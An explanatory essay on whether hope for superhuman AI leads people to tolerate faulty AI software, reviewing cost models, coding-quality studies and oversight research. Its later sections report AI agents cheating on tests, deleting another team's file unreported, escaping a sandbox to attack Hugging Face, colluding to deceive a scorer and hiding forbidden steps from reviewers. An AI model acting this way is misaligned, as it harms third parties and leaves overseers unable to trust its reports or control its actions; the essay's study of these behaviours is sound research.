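If the gain is worth a trillion dollars, and leaving the fault in place raises the chance of that gain by one in a million, the left side is a million dollars. People who expect near-omniscient machines can therefore excuse almost anything if they are free to guess *d*. But if *d* is zero, no gain is large enough to justify the fault. Word's guesses did nothing to bring superhuman machines closer, so *d* was zero and the hope of such machines could not justify them.

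The connection is less far-fetched today, because sales of imperfect models help to pay for better ones. But *d* measures the effect of leaving the fault in, not of selling the model, and a company can often fix a model and still sell it. Leaving the fault in would most plausibly help if repairing it took engineers away from the next model. Even then, the repair would usually only delay the gain, which is a much smaller loss than never getting it. A fault might also make *d* negative by driving away customers whose money the company needs.

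The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, and many people would object to that. A volunteer in a medical trial has agreed to the risk, but someone harmed by a faulty program may not have, and may get no share of the gain.

### When waiting is reasonable

People who tolerate a fault often hope only that the next model won't have it, which is a much more modest hope than runaway self-improvement. That can be a good reason to wait. Suppose a fault costs $10,000 a month, and a repair that works at once costs $60,000. If a better model is certain to arrive in four months and remove the fault for free, waiting costs $40,000, which is less than the repair.

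Now suppose there is an even chance that the model will take four months or twenty-four. The expected cost of waiting is

½ × $40,000 + ½ × $240,000 = $140,000,

which is more than twice the cost of the repair. Waiting beats an immediate repair only if the chance of the early date is above 90%.

A manager could also wait four months and then pay for the repair if the model hasn't arrived. With even chances, this costs $40,000 plus half of $60,000, or $70,000, still slightly more than repairing at once. But the deadline makes waiting much less expensive, and waiting becomes the cheaper choice when the chance of the early date is above two-thirds.

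Long delays have sometimes saved a lot of work. According to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company had long put off this kind of clean-up, and waiting made it a small job. But anyone who ran into the errors before April was worse off because of the wait.

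The decision changes when the seller makes it, because in the table the seller bears a fifth of the fault's monthly cost and the users bear the rest.

| Who pays | Repair now | Wait, if the model is certain in 4 months | Wait, with an even chance of 4 or 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $60,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| Users | $0 | $32,000 | $112,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |

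The seller saves money by waiting in both cases, although in the uncertain case waiting costs everyone combined $80,000 more than a repair. This seller would be willing to wait up to thirty months. Even a seller who doesn't believe in superhuman machines has reason to wait if someone else bears the cost. Refunds, legal liability and lost customers can all shift some of that cost back to the seller.

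### "Just ship it and wait"

Some developers openly advise waiting for better models. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a February 2026 podcast that Versolexis transcribed, "We build for the model six months from now." He advised startup founders to look for things that models do badly, because the models will improve and "you just have to wait".

Cherny's own bet succeeded. When Claude Code was new, it wrote perhaps a tenth of his code, and he has since stopped writing code by hand. But founders whose bets failed are less likely to appear on podcasts, and Cherny's employer sells the models. In the example above, waiting six months is exactly as good as repairing, so even a short delay to the promised model would make waiting the wrong choice.

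Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, was blunter in Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a 2026 interview with Cherny. He said that if an agent isn't working yet, developers have to trust that it will: "With that belief alone, just ship it and wait." Out of context, this reads almost like an exaggerated version of the attitude Lanier attacked.

In context it is more careful. Sengottuvelu also said that the product has to work today, or Ramp would have no business. He described several layers of safeguards, and he looks for jobs where a bug could do only limited harm. The agents he was discussing work mainly for Ramp's own staff, so the company bears much of the harm from their mistakes.

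His colleague Austin Ray added that a fix for today's model may become "technical debt", meaning old code that slows down later work. Ramp has repeatedly had to remove such fixes after a new model made them unnecessary. The simple example leaves out the cost of removal. If that is $15,000, the $60,000 fix really costs $75,000, and it becomes reasonable to wait a month and a half longer.

Cherny also doesn't wait for later models to clean up Anthropic's code. Fortune (2026) reports that a team of Claude instances reviews each proposed change before a person approves it, while other automated routines tidy the code and look for security holes. "Find the bottleneck, solve the bottleneck," he said. His advice to wait is about what models can do, and he doesn't extend it to bugs his team can fix now.

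Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has used future AI to excuse a different kind of present harm. In October 2024 an interviewer asked him whether companies could meet AI's demand for energy without missing climate goals. ITPro reports that he expected the world to miss those goals anyway, and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

This is close to the reasoning Lanier objected to, although it concerns electricity rather than software. The argument is also weak. Missing a target is no reason to miss it by more, since each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming. AI might also help with the climate even if governments limited the energy it used. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet, and pointed out that Schmidt has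 a large financial stake in AI companies. If the bet fails, most of the losses will fall on people who never agreed to it.

In a later commentary for Fortune on who should pay for AI's electricity, Schmidt (2026) warned of a backlash if people come to believe that companies are building the technology "on their backs".

A subtler excuse is to treat every failure as a failure of "existing models". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expected advocates to say this about the agents whose research papers the human experts rejected. The excuse is partly fair when applied to forecasts, because a failure in July is weak evidence of what a model can do two years later. It does not excuse a product's faults, because customers can use only existing models.

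### Does talk of superintelligence distract people?

Other critics think fear of future machines does as much harm as hope does. In late 2023 the leader of the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, opened a meeting on AI by asking his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna begin their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, with this scene. They call the language of p(doom) a ruse that leaves people "too distracted to see the daily harms being done in its name".

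One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 after a facial recognition program matched his driving licence photograph to a picture of a thief. The detectives did not admit the mistake until he held the picture next to his face. In 2023 the city's police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. These cases resemble Lanier's reversed Turing test, because the program seemed reliable only while the police failed to compare the suspects with the images themselves.

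Williams was arrested almost three years before ChatGPT made talk of superintelligence common, so such talk did not cause the arrest. Bender and Hanna's argument is about what happened afterwards, when lawmakers could have spent more time on facial recognition and less on doomsday. Showing that talk of doomsday diverted them would require some idea of what they would have done without it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) went through the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found it largely unsupported. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the debate, and draws companies and politicians towards future risks. The researchers answered that ChatGPT better explains the investment, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries. They added that California's governor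 had signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

Their evidence shows that politicians can still deal with present harms, but not that they do so as much as they otherwise would. Swoboda and colleagues accept there may be some trade-offs. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, so he has an interest in the question, as the critics of AI companies do.

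The evidence about the public is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

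One result did suggest that the doomsday headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this. It found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Reading five headlines is very different from running a government department or an AI company, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. The experiments also tested fear, whereas Lanier worried about hope, which might make people more forgiving.

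### Believers who want to slow down

Expecting a runaway does not always make people complacent, and many who expect one want stricter standards now. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research and society could keep up. It expected to slow down or pause itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025. People who expect a runaway have an extra reason to care about faults, because a machine that builds its successor might pass its faults on.

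Critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company had filed papers for its share sale a week earlier, and that some observers suspected it of trying to build excitement. In February it had dropped a pledge to train models only if it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed the June statement as a way to "manufacture public trust".

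The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Dear AI Companies* that if the companies believed their technology was likely to cause terrible harm, they would stop and try to make everyone else stop, and that otherwise they were frightening millions of people for profit. But a company might sincerely believe in the danger and also believe, like Kaplan, that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. That position is consistent but also very convenient, because it lets a company excuse its haste by pointing to its rivals, much as others excuse faults by pointing to the next model.

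Even a sincere call for a pause is only a partial reply to Lanier. Anthropic's proposal is about how fast future models should arrive, so a company could support it and still sell carelessly made software. Newport asked AI companies to explain the benefits of their products and justify the drawbacks, as ordinary makers of consumer products do. A company can do that whether or not it expects runaway self-improvement.

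## Are people accepting faulty AI software, and is that hope the reason?

Lanier claims that people put up with bad software because they believe superhuman machines are coming. There is strong evidence that AI software has faults, but the evidence that people knowingly accept them is mixed. The main studies of how programmers use AI did not measure what those programmers expect of future machines.

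### Right most of the time

Someone who relies on an AI model needs it to be right every time, not just usually. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference with 544 short questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, word order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

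On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. To pass a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly four times, or 16 times in all. The same five models passed 86% of families on average. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 61% (0.97<sup>16</sup>). The best models did better because they tend to get the same few questions wrong each time.

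Some of these failures look like the brittleness Lanier described. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually got only one wrong, so a small change of detail was enough to cause an error. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the question as written. Microsoft Word's guesses annoyed Lanier for much the same reason.

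The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On the first question of each family, a single person was right 91% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. No one tested people on the 16-answer version.

### Code that works but is not secure

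A program can do everything its user wants and still let attackers in. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 security holes in real programs, removed the code around each one, and had six AI agents write replacement code. They removed a function, a file or a larger part of the program, which gave 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security.

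The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted attack in only 25% of the tasks, and the worst did so in 16%. In one task, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and the service passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden tests of whether it worked, so anyone who tried it would have thought it was fine. But the service failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a tool that lets an uploaded file choose what kinds of object the program creates.

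Every task comes from a place where the original code had a security hole, so the original programmers would have scored zero, and the scores don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with an extra sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 25% to 46%, and two others gained about 16 points, while the code worked almost as often as before. The fourth hardly improved. Some of the holes existed because nobody had asked for security, which fits Brooks's view that the hard part of software is deciding what to say. But most of the code stayed insecure even with the reminder.

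Lanier's complaint about old code also has some support. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every leading agent in its tests copied security holes from the surrounding code. The agents identified the holes they had introduced in about 70% of later reviews, so they often copied flaws they could recognize.

Newer AI models tend to write safer code, but not dependably. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 380,800 programs by 32 models from seven families. In every family, the newest models wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest. But every family still produced working code that was insecure, and some of the newest models brought back weaknesses that earlier ones had avoided. A company that leaves a security flaw unfixed until the next model arrives is therefore taking a risk.

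### Is it worse than what people write?

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on 302,600 changes that AI tools had made to public programs. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Most problems were "code smells", meaning untidy code that is harder to maintain but may never fail. The tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Nearly a quarter of the problems they introduced were still in the latest version of the program.

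AI code looks better when it is compared directly with human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' changes were slightly less likely than people's to cause bugs later, though the difference was statistically significant at only one stage of the projects' lives. Rahman and Shihab, as summarised in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found that programmers change agents' code less often than human code. When they do change it, they are more often correcting a mistake than adapting the code to a new need, which is not true of human code.

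The "human" code in these comparisons probably includes some that AI wrote, which hides some of the difference between the two groups, whichever is better. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 changes by Claude Code in one collection of public programs. Most studies search for the agent's own account, a method that would have found 3.3% of those changes.

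AI software has many faults, but it is not clear that it has more than software that people would otherwise have written. This weakens Lanier's case, because people who accept AI code may not be lowering their standards.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of what happens inside a company. It followed 802 developers at one software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

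By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. He and colleagues could link a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at about the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

The share of changes that developers reversed fell slightly, whereas it would have risen if the extra code had been full of obvious faults. This counts against Lanier, but only to a limited extent, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for years. The study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage.

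The figures on review support Lanier better. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. For every 100 changes before, 11 went in without human review. Those 100 became 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. AI reviewers checked most of the changes that people didn't, and 84% of all changes by the end.

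But this looks more like overload than complacency. People reviewed more than twice as many changes in total as before, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that the volume of changes pushed developers towards AI reviewers. In the same study, 89% said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid.

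*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in the review of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on changes made with AI as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. If reviewers were making special allowances for AI, comments on the other changes should have fallen much less. Some of those other changes may have involved undetected AI, but a shortage of time explains both declines more simply.

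### Much more code, slightly more software

Across the industry, most of the extra code has not reached users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

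Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers blame human steps that have not changed, such as reviewing code and launching apps. This is some evidence that people still check code before releasing it, since a developer who had stopped caring about faults could have published far more.

Customers have not simply accepted the extra software either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps have almost no users. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people have trouble finding the good ones, and the data cannot show which. If the apps are poor, people are rejecting bad software, whereas Lanier feared they would accept it.

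### Slower, but convinced they were faster

The best support for Lanier's suspicion that people overrate their machines is a trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers chose at random whether they could use AI on each task.

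The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. They didn't have to use AI on those tasks, so they chose a tool that was slowing them down.

This is close to Lanier's Turing test in reverse, because people gave a machine credit for help it had not provided. It isn't an example of tolerating faulty software, though, because the projects had strict standards and other developers usually reviewed the work before accepting it. The developers also couldn't have been excusing the delay for the sake of better machines later, because they didn't know about it.

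The result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and with AI they now took an estimated 18% less time. The other 47 took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

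### Trusting a machine is not the same as forgiving it

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads them to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the machine failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in aviation and in medical diagnosis with AI, and adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether the user is accountable for the result.

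*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a systematic review which found that wrong advice from medical decision-support programs leads people into mistakes. How the program presents its advice and how much effort the user puts into checking it both affect the result. The paper also describes recent work on language models, in which fluent help made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

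Programmers show a similar pattern. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford, who ran the experiment with a model from 2022, also found that participants who trusted the assistant less wrote code with fewer security holes. Like Lanier's claim, this links an attitude towards AI to faulty software, but the attitude is trust in the tool they were using.

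The obvious remedies for over-reliance do not always work. According to *Trusting the Tool*, an explanation from the AI can make people rely on it even more, unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. The evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). In some experiments people relied on the machine more under pressure, and in others they relied on it less.

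The believers Lanier described see a program's fault and excuse it because they expect something better, whereas people with automation bias do not see it. Once someone points the fault out, a person who had trusted the program too much will want to fix it, but a person who is counting on the next model may leave it alone.

### What do users expect?

The studies of coding provide little evidence on whether hope is the reason people accept faulty AI software. Demirer and colleagues analyzed data on how developers use their tools, and He and colleagues analyzed company records. Neither source includes beliefs about the future. Becker and colleagues asked about beliefs, but only about how much the current tools would help.

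A survey that METR (2026) published in May comes closer. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The multiplier therefore rose about 54% in the past year, and they expected it to rise 25% in the next. They expected better tools but slower gains, which someone expecting runaway self-improvement would be unlikely to forecast. However, METR did not ask whether they forgave faults because they expected better tools, and they may have larger hopes for later years that a one-year forecast doesn't capture.

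The other possible causes have more evidence behind them.

- **Usefulness:** Developers at He and colleagues' company got more done without having to undo a larger share of it. A tool can be worth using even if it makes mistakes.
- **Convenience:** Developers in METR's second trial avoided working without AI even though METR was paying them $50 an hour.
- **Price:** The company's spending on Claude Code rose from an average of $42 to $856 a month for each developer who wrote pull requests. Even the higher figure is less than METR paid a developer for six hours' work in its first trial.
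- **Employers' orders:** Shopify has told its staff that it expects them to use AI well, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not taken it up.
- **Competition:** A firm whose rivals release new features twice as often may ship a fault that it would otherwise have fixed. A study of one company can't show how much this matters.

Orders from managers have less effect than they appear to. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 10% when the order came, and most of the later growth followed developers' own use of the tools. But if Lanier is right, such orders are the most likely reason. An executive who expects superhuman machines might set a target that leaves no time for review, and engineers who don't share that belief would then ship faulty software, so a survey of the engineers would not detect the belief.

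### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether hope makes people tolerate faults, researchers would have to change the hope and keep everything else the same. They could randomly assign programmers and managers to read real forecasts, either from experts who expect superhuman AI within a few years or from experts who think it is decades away. Everyone would then review the same AI-written programs and decide whether to release each one, pay to repair it or reject it. Their pay would depend on how well the released programs worked for users.

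The researchers would tell participants about some of the faults and hide others. They would also randomly vary the cost of a repair, the deadline and a manager's instructions. Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Possible cause | Faults that people know about | Faults that people have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Hope for better machines | People leave more of them after reading the optimistic forecasts | The forecasts make little difference |
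| Too much trust in the present tool | People fix them once they know | People miss more of them when they believe the tool is reliable |
| Cost or lack of time | People leave more of them when repairs are expensive, whatever they have read | People miss more of them when the deadline is short |
| Employers' orders | People leave more of them when a manager demands speed | People search less when a manager demands speed |

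Some of the known faults should do harm that no later model could undo, such as leaking customers' medical records. Leaving a slow search function for the next model to fix may be sensible. But if optimistic forecasts also led people to leave the leak unfixed, they would be using the future as an excuse, as Lanier said.

The experiment would need many more people than METR's trials. If 30% of participants normally left a known fault in place and hope raised this to 35%, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hope raised the figure to 40%, they would need about 360 in each group.

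They would also have to check that the forecasts changed what people believed, since a few pages of reading may not. Suppose the optimistic group put the chance of superhuman AI by 2035 ten percentage points higher than the other group did, and left two percentage points more of the known faults in place. Each extra point of belief would then have raised the share of faults left in place by 0.2 points, provided that the reading affected people's decisions only through that belief. If the reading didn't change their beliefs at all, the experiment wouldn't test Lanier's claim.

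Executives would be the hardest to recruit and the most important. The researchers could give them the same forecasts and ask them to set a release date and a budget for review, then have engineers who hadn't read the forecasts write the software within those limits. If the optimistic executives' engineers shipped more faults, hope would be causing bad software even though the engineers didn't share it.

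## Would faults in the seed stop a runaway or make it more dangerous?

Lanier hated bad software but also took comfort in it. He joked that if superintelligent robots were ever about to consume humanity, "our dear old species will likely be saved by a Windows crash", and the robots would linger, begging people to reboot them.

Lanier's serious version of the argument is about biotechnology. Redesigning living things requires software that predicts what each change will do. If that software stays bad, such projects stay slow and expensive, and near-immortality would be a luxury for a few, which Lanier thought the world could absorb. He expected that if immortality became cheap, engineered plagues would too. He concluded that computers' most maddening features are "the best insurance our species has" for its long-term survival. He added that those features could also turn the century into a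 "madhouse" that served the fantasies of the super-rich.

The same reasoning applies to runaway self-improvement. A seed that keeps crashing cannot complete a long chain of successors, and a machine that needs people to restart it depends on them. Lanier relied on this dependence when he considered "nanobots", robots too small to see. He thought they would either run old software, evolve too slowly to do much for millions of years, or do new things soon but need people. He left out nanobots that do new things soon without needing people, the case that worries believers in a runaway.

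Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, makes a similar argument about today's AI agents. He thinks they are far more capable than reliable, and that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. But he doesn't expect the gap to last. The driverless taxi company Waymo kept its first cars to the wide, sunny streets of suburban Phoenix, then used data from the road to improve them. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. Customers pay for reliability, so companies work hard to remove the faults that Lanier sees as insurance.

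### Breakdowns and wrong aims

Whether a fault protects anyone depends on whether it is a breakdown or a wrong aim. A breakdown stops a system from doing what it is trying to do, as when a training job crashes. A wrong aim is a fault in what the system is trying to do, or in how honest it is about what it is trying to do. For example, a coding agent may try to make the tests pass instead of making the program work.

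Breakdowns protect people because a runaway is a long series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose each generation has a 20% chance of a breakdown that nobody repairs. The chance of getting through ten generations without one is then 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If better software cuts the risk to 2% per generation, the chance rises to 82%.

A wrong aim need not stop a runaway, because a system can write correct code, run good experiments and train a more capable successor whatever it wants the successor for. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can go far beyond human ability, that such a system would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if developers build such a system with anything like today's methods. Many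 researchers think that forecast is far too gloomy, but one can reject it and still accept that a machine with wrong aims becomes more dangerous as it becomes more reliable.

Testing also removes faults that crash a program more readily than it removes wrong aims. Developers notice a crash and fix it, but if an agent raises its score by cheating, they may mistake the result for progress, and training may reward the cheating. After many rounds of testing, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that never stopped the program from running.

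A wrong aim can also slow a runaway if it spoils the research, because an agent that fakes an improvement doesn't get a better successor. Some agents have already overstated their results in write-ups for Epoch AI. A breakdown can be dangerous if it happens in the safeguards, for example if monitoring software crashes while the agents keep running. Faults therefore provide Lanier's insurance only if they prevent a system from building capable successors or doing other dangerous work.

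### "Docile enough to tell us"

Good's argument required the first ultraintelligent machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine must know a method of control and be willing to explain it truthfully, and people must be able to recognise that the method works. Greater intelligence helps only with knowing a method. A machine with wrong aims might know how people could control it but describe a method that fails.

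Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried something similar on a small scale by asking models whether they had done anything prohibited during a test. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed, which AISI thought might be a genuine misunderstanding.

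Misunderstanding can't explain every case. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. Good's condition fails either way, because a machine that is honestly mistaken about its own conduct is no better a guide to controlling it than one that lies.

### How often do agents cheat?

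Reward hacking is researchers' term for an agent earning a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

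| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

One of the two most capable public models cheats least, so greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. AISI had reached a similar conclusion in July, after finding that every model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI thinks the details of a model's training substantially affect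 how much it cheats, which would mean developers can reduce cheating.

A low rate is only weak reassurance. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often in research as in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would cheat on about eight of every thousand tasks, and it might cheat more on difficult work. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because they could not solve those honestly. It also found that simple changes that made the test environment more secure removed 88% of the cheating without reducing success at the tasks. These changes block the shortcuts but don't change what the agents aim at.

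CyberScoop also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find more effective ways to cheat. For example, Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A crash would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents' software worked. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

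Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. The wider problem of a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend is usually called misalignment.

### Safe because of weakness

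Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

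The review was light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but METR says Anthropic did neither and that the conclusions didn't change.

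This is close to Lanier's insurance, since the machines are safe largely because of what they can't do. That protection shrinks with every improvement, and the length of the tasks models can finish, as measured by METR, is doubling every few months.

The weakness of current AI systems protects people now. As the systems get stronger, better evidence about their aims would have to replace that protection, but such evidence is hard to get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be better at covert action, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the behaviour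 or only taught the model to pass the tests.

### Can AI repair the faults?

AI agents are already good at reducing faults that someone can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores and tried again.

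The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on a single test. For each method, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each of three to five tests, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

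The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours designing methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 that the agents had tested. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

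One of their experiments comes closer to a model repairing its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design further training for an early version of the more advanced Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the ten faults. The experiment's scores didn't measure any other faults.

The agents that were supposed to remove faults sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer.

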